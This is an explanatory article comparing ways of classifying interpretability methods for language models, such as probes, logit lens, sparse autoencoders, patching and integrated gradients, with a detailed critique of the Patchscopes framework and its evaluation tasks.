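# Frameworks for unifying interpretability methods

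## Sorting methods by question, stage or object

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, turn their inputs into outputs. They use many different methods, and several groups have tried to show that some of these methods are cases of a single formula or operation. Most surveys of the field instead sort methods by what a researcher would use them for: which question a method answers, at which stage of an investigation it comes in, or which part of the network it acts on. They don't try to derive one method from another, so they need no common formula and don't have to claim that none exists. Davies and Khakzar (2024) state the motive most plainly in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, where they sort methods to avoid conflating notions of interpretability that they regard as "related but fundamentally distinct".

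Six common methods are enough to show how the schemes differ. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Let $h$ be a hidden state (the model's vector for one token at one layer) and $F$ be the score the model gives "Paris".

- A linear probe is a small classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(hW)$, that a researcher trains on many hidden states with known labels, such as whether the text names a country. High accuracy on fresh text means that the property is recoverable from $h$.
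- The logit lens multiplies $h$ by the model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$, which in normal operation turns only the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It needs no training.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds $h$ from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. It computes activations $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(hW_{enc}+b_{enc})$ and a reconstruction $\hat h=aW_{dec}+b_{dec}$, and training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$, where the second term penalises heavy use of the dictionary.
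- Activation patching takes an internal value $o$, such as a hidden state or the output of one component, and replaces it with the value $\tilde o$ from another run, say on "The capital of Italy is". The effect is $F(do(o\leftarrow\tilde o))-F(o)$, where $do$ marks the forced replacement.
- Attribution patching estimates that same difference from a gradient, as $\nabla_o F\cdot(\tilde o-o)$, without making the replacement.
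- Integrated gradients scores parts of the input. For part $i$ the score is $(x_i-\tilde x_i)\int_0^1\nabla_{x_i}F(\tilde x+\alpha(x-\tilde x))\,d\alpha$, where $\tilde x$ is a neutral baseline input.

### The schemes

Explainable AI, the older and broader field, commonly sorts methods along three axes. The first is whether an explanation is local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. The second is whether it is post hoc, produced by a method applied to a finished model, or built in, coming from a model designed to be readable from the start. The third is whether the method is model-agnostic, working on any network, or model-specific, requiring a particular architecture. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives integrated gradients as an example of a model-agnostic method and GradCAM, a method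 for convolutional image networks, as a model-specific one.

These axes barely distinguish the six methods. All six are post hoc in the broad sense, since each starts from a trained model. Davies and Khakzar use the term more narrowly, for explanations of why a model produced a given output. Linear probes and SAEs don't fit neatly into either local or global, because a researcher fits them on many examples and then reads their output on one. Methods can also be model-agnostic to different degrees. Integrated gradients needs derivatives, so it works on any differentiable network but not on a model that a user can only query. The logit lens is more restricted, because it needs hidden states that share a vector space with the model's output layer.

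*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes behaviour localisation, which finds the inputs or components responsible for a particular prediction, from information decoding, which finds out what a hidden state contains. In one of its examples, someone who suspects that a model uses the gender of nouns to work out what a pronoun refers to can ask which components drive the answer and, separately, whether and how the hidden states encode gender. Of the six methods, integrated gradients and both kinds of patching localise behaviour, while probes, SAEs and the logit lens decode information.

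Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, call the primer "technique-centric" and organize their own review by research task instead. The tasks are the study of features (their word for human-interpretable properties that hidden states encode), circuits (subgraphs of the network that carry out some behaviour) and universality (whether the same features and circuits turn up in other models or tasks). Feature studies are either targeted, where researchers test whether a representation encodes a property they chose in advance, or open-ended, where they look for all the properties it encodes. Each task has a workflow in which methods are used at particular steps, so the same method can appear in several places in the classification.

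Davies and Khakzar borrowed their division from cognitive science. The neuroscientist David Marr described an information-processing system at three levels: the goal of the computation, the representations and algorithm that achieve it, and the physical implementation. Davies and Khakzar split the middle level into semantic interpretation, the study of which latent representations a model learns and uses, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of which operations it performs over them. Probes and SAEs are semantic methods, while circuit discovery, which relies mainly on patching, is algorithmic. Methods that attribute an output to parts of the input fall under neither. Davies and Khakzar compare these methods to behaviourism in psychology, which explained conduct by stimulus and response and left out mental states, but they call them complementary to the study of internals.

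Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that earlier reviews often blur the distinction between diagnostic tools and intervention techniques. To separate the two, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* first lists the objects inside a model, such as token embeddings, hidden states, attention heads, neurons and the dictionary features of an SAE, and then describes what one can do with each. Localising methods find the objects that matter. They fall into six families: magnitude analysis, causal attribution, gradient detection, probing, vocabulary projection and circuit discovery. The paper gives each family's formula, the objects it applies to, and its advantages and limits. Steering methods change the objects to alter what the model does, by scaling them, editing weights or adding vectors.

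Cirillo and colleagues sort methods by stage. Representation visualisation observes activations without altering them and yields hypotheses. Representation disentanglement separates mixed activations into cleaner parts, causal intervention tests whether those parts matter, and circuit tracking links the parts that passed the test into a path through the network. Their worked example applies two of these stages to an image model that they fine-tuned to classify sounds from spectrograms. A visualisation showed which frequency bands most influence layer 6. Patching then took activations from a run on a vacuum cleaner and inserted them into a run on rain. Replacing the output of the first block's feed-forward module raised the "vacuum cleaner" score from 0.002 to 7.753 and flipped the prediction. Replacing the feed-forward output of either of the next two blocks also flipped it. The visualisation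 could not have shown which layers can change the prediction, because it only describes what a layer responds to.

### Where the six methods go

An asterisk marks a place that follows from a scheme's definitions and not from an explicit assignment by its authors.

| Method | Older axes (all post hoc*) | Ferrando and colleagues | Rai and colleagues | Davies and Khakzar | Zhang and colleagues | Cirillo and colleagues |
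|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Global fit, local reading*; agnostic* | Decoding | Targeted feature study | Semantic | Localising: probing | Visualisation |
| Logit lens | Local*; specific* | Decoding | Open-ended feature study; circuit study | Semantic* | Localising: vocabulary projection | Visualisation |
| SAE | Global fit, local reading*; agnostic* | Decoding | Open-ended feature study; also targeted | Semantic | An object, not a method | Disentanglement |
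| Activation patching | Local*; agnostic* | Localisation | Circuit study | Algorithmic | Localising: causal attribution | Causal intervention |
| Attribution patching | Local*; agnostic* | Localisation | Circuit study | Algorithmic* | Localising: gradient detection*; edge version under circuit discovery | Causal intervention; edge version under circuit tracking |
| Integrated gradients | Local*; agnostic | Localisation | Outside (saliency) | Outside (behaviourist)* | Localising: gradient detection | Outside (traditional) |

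The classification of integrated gradients is the least settled. Three of the schemes leave it outside the study of internals, on the ground that it relates outputs to inputs and gives little insight into what happens between them. That describes its usual use, but the formula works for any quantity through which one can differentiate, including internal ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues (2024) computed integrated gradients for single neurons, found those that process the context when it conflicts with what the model has memorised, and reweighted them so that the model followed the context more closely. Cirillo and colleagues also draw the boundary oddly. They count their main visualisation tool, an activation map, as mechanistic. This map is the gradient of a layer's activation with respect to the input, yet under their scheme the same gradient computed for the final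 output is traditional.

Frameworks put SAEs in different categories for a different reason, which is that people use them in two ways. Training an SAE is a way of finding out what hidden states contain, so Ferrando and colleagues file it under decoding, and Davies and Khakzar describe it as an unsupervised probe. Once trained, the SAE's dictionary gives other methods new parts to work on. One can project a dictionary feature onto the vocabulary, train a probe on the feature activations, or patch them. Zhang and colleagues classify these features, listing them alongside neurons and attention heads. The placement under disentanglement falls between these views because that stage prepares material for a later test. The placements are compatible, but each would give a reader a different idea of what an SAE is.

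Cirillo and colleagues classify attribution patching inconsistently. They put it under causal intervention, a group whose techniques they describe as modifying activations, but attribution patching modifies none. It runs the model once on each of two inputs, stores the activations, makes one backward pass and multiplies the gradients by the differences in activations. This operation fits better with gradient detection, where Zhang and colleagues describe scores that need no actual perturbation, although the quantity it estimates is the one patching measures. Sorting by operation and sorting by estimated quantity are both reasonable, and neither team says that it has chosen between them.

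Its edge version, edge attribution patching, changes class again. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, Zhang and colleagues multiply the change in $u$'s output between the two runs by the gradient at $v$'s input. This is the same product as before, except that the gradient is taken at a different point. Cirillo and colleagues change even less. They trained a six-layer network to reconstruct images, added noise to the images, computed an attribution score for every layer, and kept the three layers with the best scores. These layers, 1, 5 and 6, made up "the circuit". Sorting the scores and applying a cut-off moved the method from causal intervention to circuit tracking, and they warn that small changes to such cut-offs can produce different circuits.

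Multiplying the output of a single attention head by $W_U$ can count as either localisation or decoding, depending on how the researcher reads the result. If the researcher keeps only the column for "Paris", the result is one number, the head's direct contribution to that prediction. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution and classify it as localisation. If the researcher keeps every column and reads the highest-scoring tokens, the same multiplication is a logit lens on the head and counts as decoding. The two uses answer different questions ("which component raised this word's score?" and "what is in this vector?"), so the scheme seems to work as a classification of questions, but it is much less clear that it classifies methods.

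Rai and colleagues allow for this by giving the lens two tasks. In open-ended feature study, a human interprets its output. In circuit study, it can confirm a guess, as it did when Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how the small GPT-2 model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A variant of patching identified 26 attention heads, and plots of their attention patterns suggested that some of them copy the right name. A logit lens applied to the output of those heads then found the input name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Rai and colleagues use this study, which combines three kinds of technique to answer one question, as their model of a circuit workflow.

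Probes raise a smaller disagreement over the meaning of "localising". Ferrando and colleagues use it to mean finding what produced a prediction. Zhang and colleagues widen it to cover finding objects that "encode specific information", so it includes probing. Training the same kind of classifier on every layer to detect a property, then comparing the accuracies, shows where that property is easiest to read. Zhang and colleagues note that this locates a representation but does not show that the model relies on it. Cirillo and colleagues call the same procedure visualisation because the probe leaves the activations unchanged.

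Activation patching has the most stable classification, but it also has a second use. Patchscopes, whose creators also sort methods by three objectives, inserts a hidden state into another prompt in order to decode it. Semantic interpretation also uses interventions. Davies and Khakzar describe amnesic probing, which deletes everything a linear probe could use to predict a property and then measures how much worse the model's predictions become. They also cite an experiment in which researchers strengthened an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model began to mention the bridge in reply to many unrelated queries. Like patching, both interventions edit hidden states in the middle of a run. They count as semantic interpretation because the researchers wanted to know what a representation means, not which algorithm the network runs.

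### Whether sorting is enough

These schemes are useful as guidance. Rai and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food". The model probably represents somewhere that part of the text is French, but a logit lens is unlikely to reveal this, because it shows only what bears directly on the next token. A researcher with a targeted question would do better to train a probe on French and non-French text, or to use Patchscopes, which needs no training but does need a prompt that draws out the property, and these are hard to write for abstract properties. A beginner could learn this from a table of questions and suitable methods, but not from the formula for the logit lens.

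Advice about compute follows the same pattern. On one common way of counting, GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers, so patching each of them separately takes 156 extra runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching covers them all with two forward passes and one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend filtering with gradients first, then checking the remaining parts with patching. They also recommend magnitude analysis, which ranks parts by the size of their activations, as a screen that takes even less compute.

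Sorting also preserves differences between methods that a single formula can hide. A probe and an SAE both map out of a hidden state, so one formula could cover both. But a probe needs labels before training, and those labels can be reused on the next model. An SAE trains without labels but produces up to millions of unnamed dictionary features, which a person or another language model must interpret afresh for every new dictionary, as Davies and Khakzar point out. For anyone planning a study, this difference in labour may matter more than the shared form.

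These classes overlap, and the survey writers mostly know it. Ferrando and colleagues describe two dimensions rather than two separate classes, and they remark that the unembedding matrix can be treated as the weights of a probe whose classes are the vocabulary tokens. Rai and colleagues concede that another popular division, between top-down and bottom-up approaches, often blurs in practice. Even *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which firmly separates diagnosis from intervention, lists one study under both. Tang and colleagues (2024) masked neurons specific to one language, and their study appears under magnitude analysis, causal attribution and the steering method of amplitude manipulation. Switching off a neuron is the same edit whether the purpose is to observe the effect or to change the model's behavior. Some methods also fit badly everywhere; Ferrando and colleagues file a model's own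 written explanations as an "edge case" of decoding. The overlap is harmless in a guide to methods and would be a serious problem only for a claim that every method fits exactly one class.

A more serious problem is that a method's class predicts almost nothing about its results. The primer puts input attribution methods in one class, yet Ferrando and colleagues cite several studies in which these methods disagree about the same predictions. Activation patching and attribution patching share a class in one scheme but not in another, and neither scheme helps predict whether their scores will match. Their formulas do help, because attribution patching is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion of the patching effect. The two should therefore agree when the replacement is small or the network is nearly linear around it, and should diverge otherwise. Kramár and colleagues (2024) looked for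 such failures and identified two settings in which the approximation misses components that matter.

The distinction between observing and intervening does still have some predictive value. Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in a smaller model from the text that activated them. When Huang and colleagues (2023) intervened on those neurons, they found no causal influence on the concepts in the descriptions. A user of any scheme that separates reading from testing would have expected that this could happen. But these schemes only cover what kind of conclusion a method can support, not how often observational and interventional evidence will disagree or by how much.

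The classes also don't suggest how to fix a method that fails. Attribution patching fails where the gradient is zero even though a full replacement would change the output. Integrated gradients, which was invented to fix a closely related fault in scores for inputs, averages the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. Hanna and colleagues (2024) used that average in edge attribution patching and obtained circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully. Three of the schemes leave integrated gradients, the source of this fix, outside the study of internals.

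## Patchscopes: reading a hidden state by inserting it into another prompt

In Patchscopes, a researcher takes a hidden state from one run of a language model, inserts it into a second run on a different prompt, and reads what the model writes next. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), of Google Research and Tel Aviv University, introduced the framework in *Patchscopes*. Earlier researchers had mostly used this kind of replacement, called activation patching, to find which parts of a network an output depends on. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use it to translate a hidden state into text, and they argue that many earlier methods perform the same operation with different settings.

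### The operation

One Patchscopes example tests whether the largest city in the United States can be recovered from a model's hidden state for the country. The researcher first runs the model on a source prompt, which can be any sentence that mentions the United States, and saves the state at the token "States" in some layer. In these models, a token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so "States" is the only token of the name whose state can reflect both words. The researcher then runs the model on a target prompt, "The largest city in x", where x is a placeholder. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the state at x with the saved state, and the model continues as usual. If "New York City" appears in the next 20 tokens, the answer was recoverable from the saved state.

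Four settings fix the source: a prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $\mathcal M$ and a layer $\ell$. Five settings fix the target: a prompt $T$, a position $i^*$, a mapping function $f$, a model $\mathcal M^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$. The replacement itself is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}\leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

where $h$ is a state from the source run and $\bar h$ one from the target run. In the example $i$ is the position of "States", $i^*$ is the position of x at the end of the prompt, and $f$ is the identity, so the state goes in unchanged. Both runs use the same model. The two layers are free, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every pair. The function $f$ becomes necessary when the two layers or models represent things differently, or when their states differ in length.

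Above layer $\ell^*$, the attention layers combine the inserted state with "The largest city in". They have no access to the rest of the source sentence, so any information from that sentence in the output must have come through the one inserted vector. However, the placeholder's original states remain in the layers below $\ell^*$, where later generated tokens can still attend to them, and when $\ell^*$ is high the model sometimes describes the letter x instead.

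### Earlier methods as settings

The logit lens follows from moving the target layer to the end. If $\ell^*$ is the last layer $L$, no attention remains through which the target prompt could affect the next token. Only the unembedding matrix is left to apply, so $T$ drops out and the output is

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U f(h_i^\ell)).$$

When $f$ is the identity, this is the logit lens. Applied to "States", it only scores possible next tokens in the source sentence, without a question about cities.

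The tuned lens changes only $f$. It uses $f(h)=Ah+b$, with a separate matrix and vector for each layer, to bring a middle-layer state closer to the final state the model would have reached. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted their version on pairs of states from layers $\ell$ and $L$ by minimising $\sum\|Ah^\ell+b-h^L\|^2$. They list the same settings for Din and colleagues' linear shortcuts, which save time by stopping a model's computation early.

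*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a single hidden state can predict tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the state at "in" produces "New", but it may also already determine "York". Two of the paper's four variants insert the state, unchanged and at the same layer, at the end of another prompt, which is either a fixed phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" or a sequence of ten trained vectors. The other two variants are trained linear maps with no target prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues merge the four into one entry with a linear $f$ and a target prompt, a combination that Pal and colleagues did not run. This obscures the source of the improvement, because the best results came from the trained prompt with $f$ as the identity. That variant reached over 48% accuracy on subsequent tokens at some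 layers, against 20.1% for a baseline built on token-pair frequencies.

The attribute lens uses a more elaborate $f$. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, wanted to know how a model gets from a subject such as Miles Davis to an attribute such as the trumpet. Let $R_c(h)$ be the final-layer state that the model computes from the subject's state $h$ in a prompt $c$ that expresses the relation, here "plays the instrument". They approximated this computation by a linear relational embedding,

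$$f(h)=\beta W_r h+b_r,\qquad W_r=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial R_c}{\partial h}\right],\qquad b_r=\mathbb E\!\left[R_c(h)-\frac{\partial R_c}{\partial h}h\right],$$

with averages over eight examples of the relation. The constant $\beta>1$ corrects for the fact that $W_r$ underestimates how far the output moves. The attribute lens applies this $f$ to the states of each layer and reads the result through the model's output layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues record it as $\ell^*=L$ with a "linear with additional variables" mapping and $T=S$, although by their own argument the target prompt has no effect when $\ell^*=L$. The relation, which "The largest city in x" puts into words, is here inside $W_r$.

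Inserting $h$ into a prompt that expresses the relation and running the model computes $R_c(h)$ itself. The linear relational embedding is a first-order approximation of that run, averaged over examples and rescaled, much as attribution patching approximates activation patching. The embedding and the patched run should agree where the model retrieves the attribute almost linearly. Hernandez and colleagues found such behaviour for 48% of their 47 relations. For others, such as a company's CEO, the approximation differed from the model's own answers.

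Simpler choices of $f$ (the identity, adding a constant vector, and a regression on eight examples) each matched the model's predictions less well. The result for a linear $f$ also depends on what the map is fitted to. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that the Jacobian-based approach had found no linear encoding of the attribute's output embedding, but that fitting maps on more examples per relation with a different objective does reveal one.

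Causal tracing uses a noisy copy of the source prompt as the target prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran a model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every hidden state. In a second run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In a third run, they added the same noise but restored one hidden state from the first run at its original token and layer. Written as a Patchscope, this has $T=S+\epsilon$, $\ell^*=\ell$, $i^*=i$ and $f$ as the identity. It fits the framework well, except that the definition requires $T$ to be a sequence of tokens, and a prompt with noise in its embeddings no longer is one.

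Attention knockout fits much less well. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe it as inserting zeros at several layers, with $f(h)=0$ and $T=S$. But in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) changed the attention mask and replaced no hidden state. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, they set the corresponding mask entry to $-\infty$, so that the softmax gives $c$ a weight of exactly zero and redistributes its weight among the other positions. Other positions can still attend to the unchanged state at $c$. Zeroing that state would remove its information for every position, and $r$ would still attend to it. Leaving biases and normalisation aside, a zero state gives an attention score of $0$, and $e^0=1$ is a positive weight before the softmax normalises it. The same paper contains a better match, sublayer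 knockout, which sets the outputs of attention or feed-forward sublayers to zero for ten consecutive layers. But this removes only what those sublayers add to the hidden state and leaves the rest in place.

Image captioning uses different source and target models. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained one linear layer to map the states of an image encoder into the language model GPT-J, without changing either model. The listed settings are a language model as $\mathcal M^*$, an affine $f$ and $\ell^*=L$. The target layer must be a mistake, because Merullo and colleagues inserted the mapped states at the input, as up to 196 vectors before the words "A picture of". A vector inserted at the last layer could only produce scores for one token. With $\ell^*$ set to the input layer and several positions replaced at once, captioning fits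 the framework naturally and is closer to the "largest city" example than to the logit lens.

### Objectives and criteria

Ghandeharioun and colleagues sort the methods by what a researcher wants to inspect. Some estimate the model's output distribution from an earlier layer, some extract an attribute of a subject, and some trace entity resolution, in which a model combines the tokens of a name into a representation of the thing named. They class early exiting and captioning as applications. The three criteria are expressiveness (how freely the method can describe what it finds), no need for training data, and robustness across layers. The table gives Ghandeharioun and colleagues' settings, including those that don't match the original methods, and the marks from their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML. Unless the table says otherwise, $f$ is the identity and both runs use one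 model.

| Method | Objective | Listed settings | Expressive | Free of training data | Robust across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Output distribution | $\ell^*=L$ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Tuned lens | Output distribution | $\ell^*=L$, $f$ affine | ✓ | Needs data for mapping | ✓ |
| Future Lens | Output distribution | $\ell^*=\ell$, $f$ linear, $T$ fixed or trained | ✓ | Needs data for mapping | ✓✓ |
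| New: word-repetition prompt | Output distribution | $\ell^*=\ell$, $T$ repeats tokens | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓✓ |
| Attribute lens | Attribute extraction | $\ell^*=L$, $f$ linear with extra variables, $T=S$ | ✓ | Needs data for approximation | ✓✓ |
| Probing | Attribute extraction | N/A | ✗ | Needs data for probe | ✓ |
| New: question prompt | Attribute extraction | any $\ell^*$, $T$ states the relation | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓✓ |
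| Causal tracing | Entity resolution | $\ell^*=\ell$, $T=S+\epsilon$ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓✓ |
| Attention knockout | Entity resolution | several $\ell^*$, $f=0$, $T=S$ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓✓ |
| New: description prompt | Entity resolution | $\ell^*=\ell$, $T$ lists subjects with descriptions | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓✓ |
| New: description by a larger model | Entity resolution | as above, $\mathcal M^*$ larger | ✓✓✓ | Needs data for mapping | ✓✓ |
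| Linear shortcuts | Application | $\ell^*=L$, $f$ affine | ✓ | Needs data for mapping | ✓ |
| Captioning | Application | $\ell^*=L$, $f$ affine, $\mathcal M^*$ a language model | ✓ | Needs data for mapping | ✓ |

The formula doesn't determine a method's objective. The tuned lens and linear shortcuts have identical settings but fall under different objectives because people use them for different things. To that extent, the framework sorts methods by purpose, as the surveys do.

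The criteria show what Ghandeharioun and colleagues were trying to improve, but are imprecise as measurements. The paper gives no rule for when a method gets one mark or two. The word-repetition prompt gets the top mark for robustness even though it did no better in the first ten layers than the logit lens, which gets a cross. Future Lens is marked down for needing training data, although its fixed-prompt variant needs none. The expressiveness column is fairer, because a probe can only return one of the classes in its training set and causal tracing only returns a number, while a model that continues a prompt can produce any text.

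### What the framework unifies

Probing is the only method in the table without a configuration. Ghandeharioun and colleagues name probes, vocabulary projections and interventions as the three prominent approaches to inspecting hidden states, but they claim only that their framework covers earlier work on the last two. The empty entry is consistent with that claim, but it means the framework leaves out what they call arguably the most common method for checking which attributes a state encodes.

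Algebraically, a linear probe can be written as a Patchscope. A linear probe with $k$ classes computes $k$ scores $Vh$. Choose $k$ vocabulary tokens to stand for the classes, and let $U$ be their rows of $W_U$. If those rows are linearly independent, some matrix $A$ satisfies $UA=V$, and a Patchscope with $\ell^*=L$ and $f(h)=Ah$ gives these tokens exactly the probe's scores (ignoring the normalisation before the output). But any $k$ such tokens would do, "cat" and "dog" as well as "France" and "Italy", because the scores come from the probe's trained weights and not from the target model's knowledge of words. A definition that included this case would include almost any trained map, so it was probably right to leave the entry empty.

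Causal tracing can be described with the same settings as a Patchscope, but it is used to answer a different question. Meng and colleagues measured how much restoring a hidden state raised the probability of the right answer, compared with a run with noise alone. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. This shows that the state matters to the prediction, but the method doesn't involve reading generated text or describe what the state contains. The definition of a Patchscope includes replacing the state but not comparing the runs, which is needed to measure the causal effect.

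Later studies have continued to use causal tracing to answer causal questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same three runs to find where a model processes subject information, and reports the percentage of the lost probability that each restoration recovers. Geva and colleagues distinguish knockout from causal tracing because knockout tests where critical information propagates, not where it is located. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) uses a knockout of module outputs alongside causal tracing on Qwen and DeepSeek models, because tracing did not sufficiently suppress the influence of the attention modules. If $f(h)=0$, the result cannot depend on the source state, so nothing about that state can be decoded from it.

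Ghandeharioun and colleagues concede much of this in their appendix. They write that most earlier patching work answers "a different question", about whether a state plays a key role in the prediction, and gives only indirect signals about entity resolution. They also write that the notation is "not in itself a contribution of this work". They argue that it is useful because it connects seemingly unrelated methods, such as the logit lens and attention knockout, makes it easy to devise better configurations, and shows which combinations nobody has tried.

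The first of these benefits is the weakest, at least for the chosen pair, since the logit lens doesn't use a target prompt and knockout doesn't use a source state. The argument that the framework reveals untried combinations of settings is much stronger. Most earlier patching kept one model and one prompt. Treating the prompt, position, layer and model as separate settings suggests new experiments, such as using a target prompt written to ask a specific question or inserting a smaller model's states into a larger model. Another is moving a state to an earlier position in the same prompt, which raised accuracy from 19.57% to 50% on 46 two-step questions whose structure the researchers knew in advance. Pal and colleagues had independently tried some of these combinations, with generic prompts and matching layers. A list of settings can suggest useful experiments even if several of its entries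 describe older methods inaccurately.

### What later computation can add

The layers that run after the insertion make it possible to answer a question in words, but they also encode knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this computation can add to the inserted state, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the state itself stored all the information. They claim that the information can be decoded from the state via the remaining computation. In the running example, the output would be the same whether the state of "States" contained New York or only identified the country, with the later layers supplying its largest city.

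A demonstration in their slides shows the problem. They took a state from layer 3 for "Cape Town" and inserted it into "Tell me a story about X", and the model wrote about a young girl named Nandi who lived there in a small apartment. Nandi was clearly not in the state. When they inserted the same state into a prompt about latitude and longitude, the model gave coordinates to six decimal places, but they were roughly five degrees north of the real city. Merullo and colleagues describe the same risk in captioning, where a model that has recognised a beach may also mention a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text.

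Meng and colleagues' work suggests that this problem arises in practice for facts. In one experiment, they restored a clean state but kept the later feed-forward modules at that token as they were in the noisy run. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect on the answer, while the effect of states from higher layers depended little on those modules. So a low-layer state for "Space Needle" seems to bring back "Seattle" only because later modules supply the link, and a Patchscope that lets those modules run could decode "Seattle" from it for the same reason. Higher layers may add knowledge too, since Geva and colleagues found that attention heads there often encode mappings from subjects to attributes in their weights.

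Choosing $\ell^*$ therefore involves a trade-off. Inserting a state early gives the model many layers in which to interpret the question, but those layers can also add information that the state didn't contain. Inserting it at the last layer leaves almost no room for such additions, but then the target prompt can't be used to ask about the state.

The difficulty is smaller when the answer could only have come from the source prompt. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024), in a blog post also titled *Patchscopes*, take the hidden state at "It" in "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…" and insert it into a prompt made of repeated words, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". From layer 4, the model answers "Patchscopes". The model was unlikely to produce that name from general knowledge, and the repeated words don't hint at it, so the inserted state must have carried it.

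## Next-token prediction, attribute extraction and entity resolution as tests

The evidence for Patchscopes comes mainly from three tasks: next-token prediction, attribute extraction and entity resolution. Each task corresponds to one of the three objectives by which Patchscopes classifies earlier methods. Later researchers reused attribute extraction to test verbalisers, language models that receive another model's hidden states and describe them in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that a model can do equally well on that task without access to any hidden state.

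### Next-token prediction

Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to know how early a model's hidden states determine the token it will produce. They drew 12,000 random samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and cut each off at a random length. They used 10,000 to fit their version of the tuned lens and 2,000 for evaluation. The models were LLaMA2 (13 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), Pythia (12 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion).

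Two scores compare the estimate from layer $\ell$ with $p^L$, the model's last-layer distribution. Let $\tilde t$ be the token that the method ranks first. Precision@1 is the share of samples in which $\tilde t$ is also the token with the highest probability under $p^L$. Surprisal is $-\log p^L(\tilde t)$, so lower is better, and it gives partial credit when $\tilde t$ is not the model's top token but still has a high probability. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "Lyon" 0.3, a method that ranks "Lyon" first scores 0 on precision for that sample. Its surprisal is about 1.2 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.7 for "Paris" and 6.9 for a token with a probability of 0.001.

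From layer 10 upwards, the word-repetition prompt beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models, by up to 98% (presumably a relative gain) in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, every method did badly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. Five random sets of repeated words gave similar results in LLaMA2, so the choice of words seems to matter little. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried a target prompt of padding followed by a single token, which used the same remaining layers but gave no examples of repetition. It did worse overall, which suggests that the examples contribute to the gain.

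The comparison gives the methods unequal amounts of computation. A lens goes straight from layer $\ell$ to the output, while a Patchscope at layer 18 of LLaMA2 still has 22 layers to run. A high Patchscope score therefore shows that the state contains enough information for the model to finish its prediction without the rest of the text. It doesn't show that the model had already computed its prediction by that layer, which is closer to what a lens measures.

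Next-token prediction needs no labeled data, because the model's own output supplies the right answer for any text. But a copy of the model that reads the whole text therefore gets every answer right by definition, so a good score can't be evidence of information beyond the text. The useful result is how the score changes from layer to layer.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also inserted states from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family, after fitting an affine map between their layers. Precision reached about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia at the best pairs of layers.

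### Attribute extraction

The second task applies the "largest city" prompt and similar ones to facts that Hernandez and colleagues collected. For each subject, Ghandeharioun and colleagues sampled five Wikipedia passages that mention it and took the hidden state at the last token of its name. They kept a fact only if GPT-J, given the question with the subject's name written out, produced the answer within 20 tokens. They then dropped relations with fewer than 15 examples, which left 12 relations and 1,453 examples.

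The baseline was a logistic regression probe for each layer, with three-fold cross-validation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over source layers.

| Relation | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit: outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | Patchscope |
| Substance: phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | Patchscope |
| Tool: task | 10.1 | 48.1 | Patchscope |
| Company: CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | Patchscope |
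| Country: currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | Patchscope |
| Food: country | 5.1 | 63.8 | Patchscope |
| Fruit: inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | Neither |
| Athlete: position | 75.9 | 72.2 | Neither |
| Athlete: sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | Neither |
| Product: company | 58.9 | 63.2 | Neither |
| Star: constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | Neither |
| Object: superclass | 65.6 | 54.8 | Probe |

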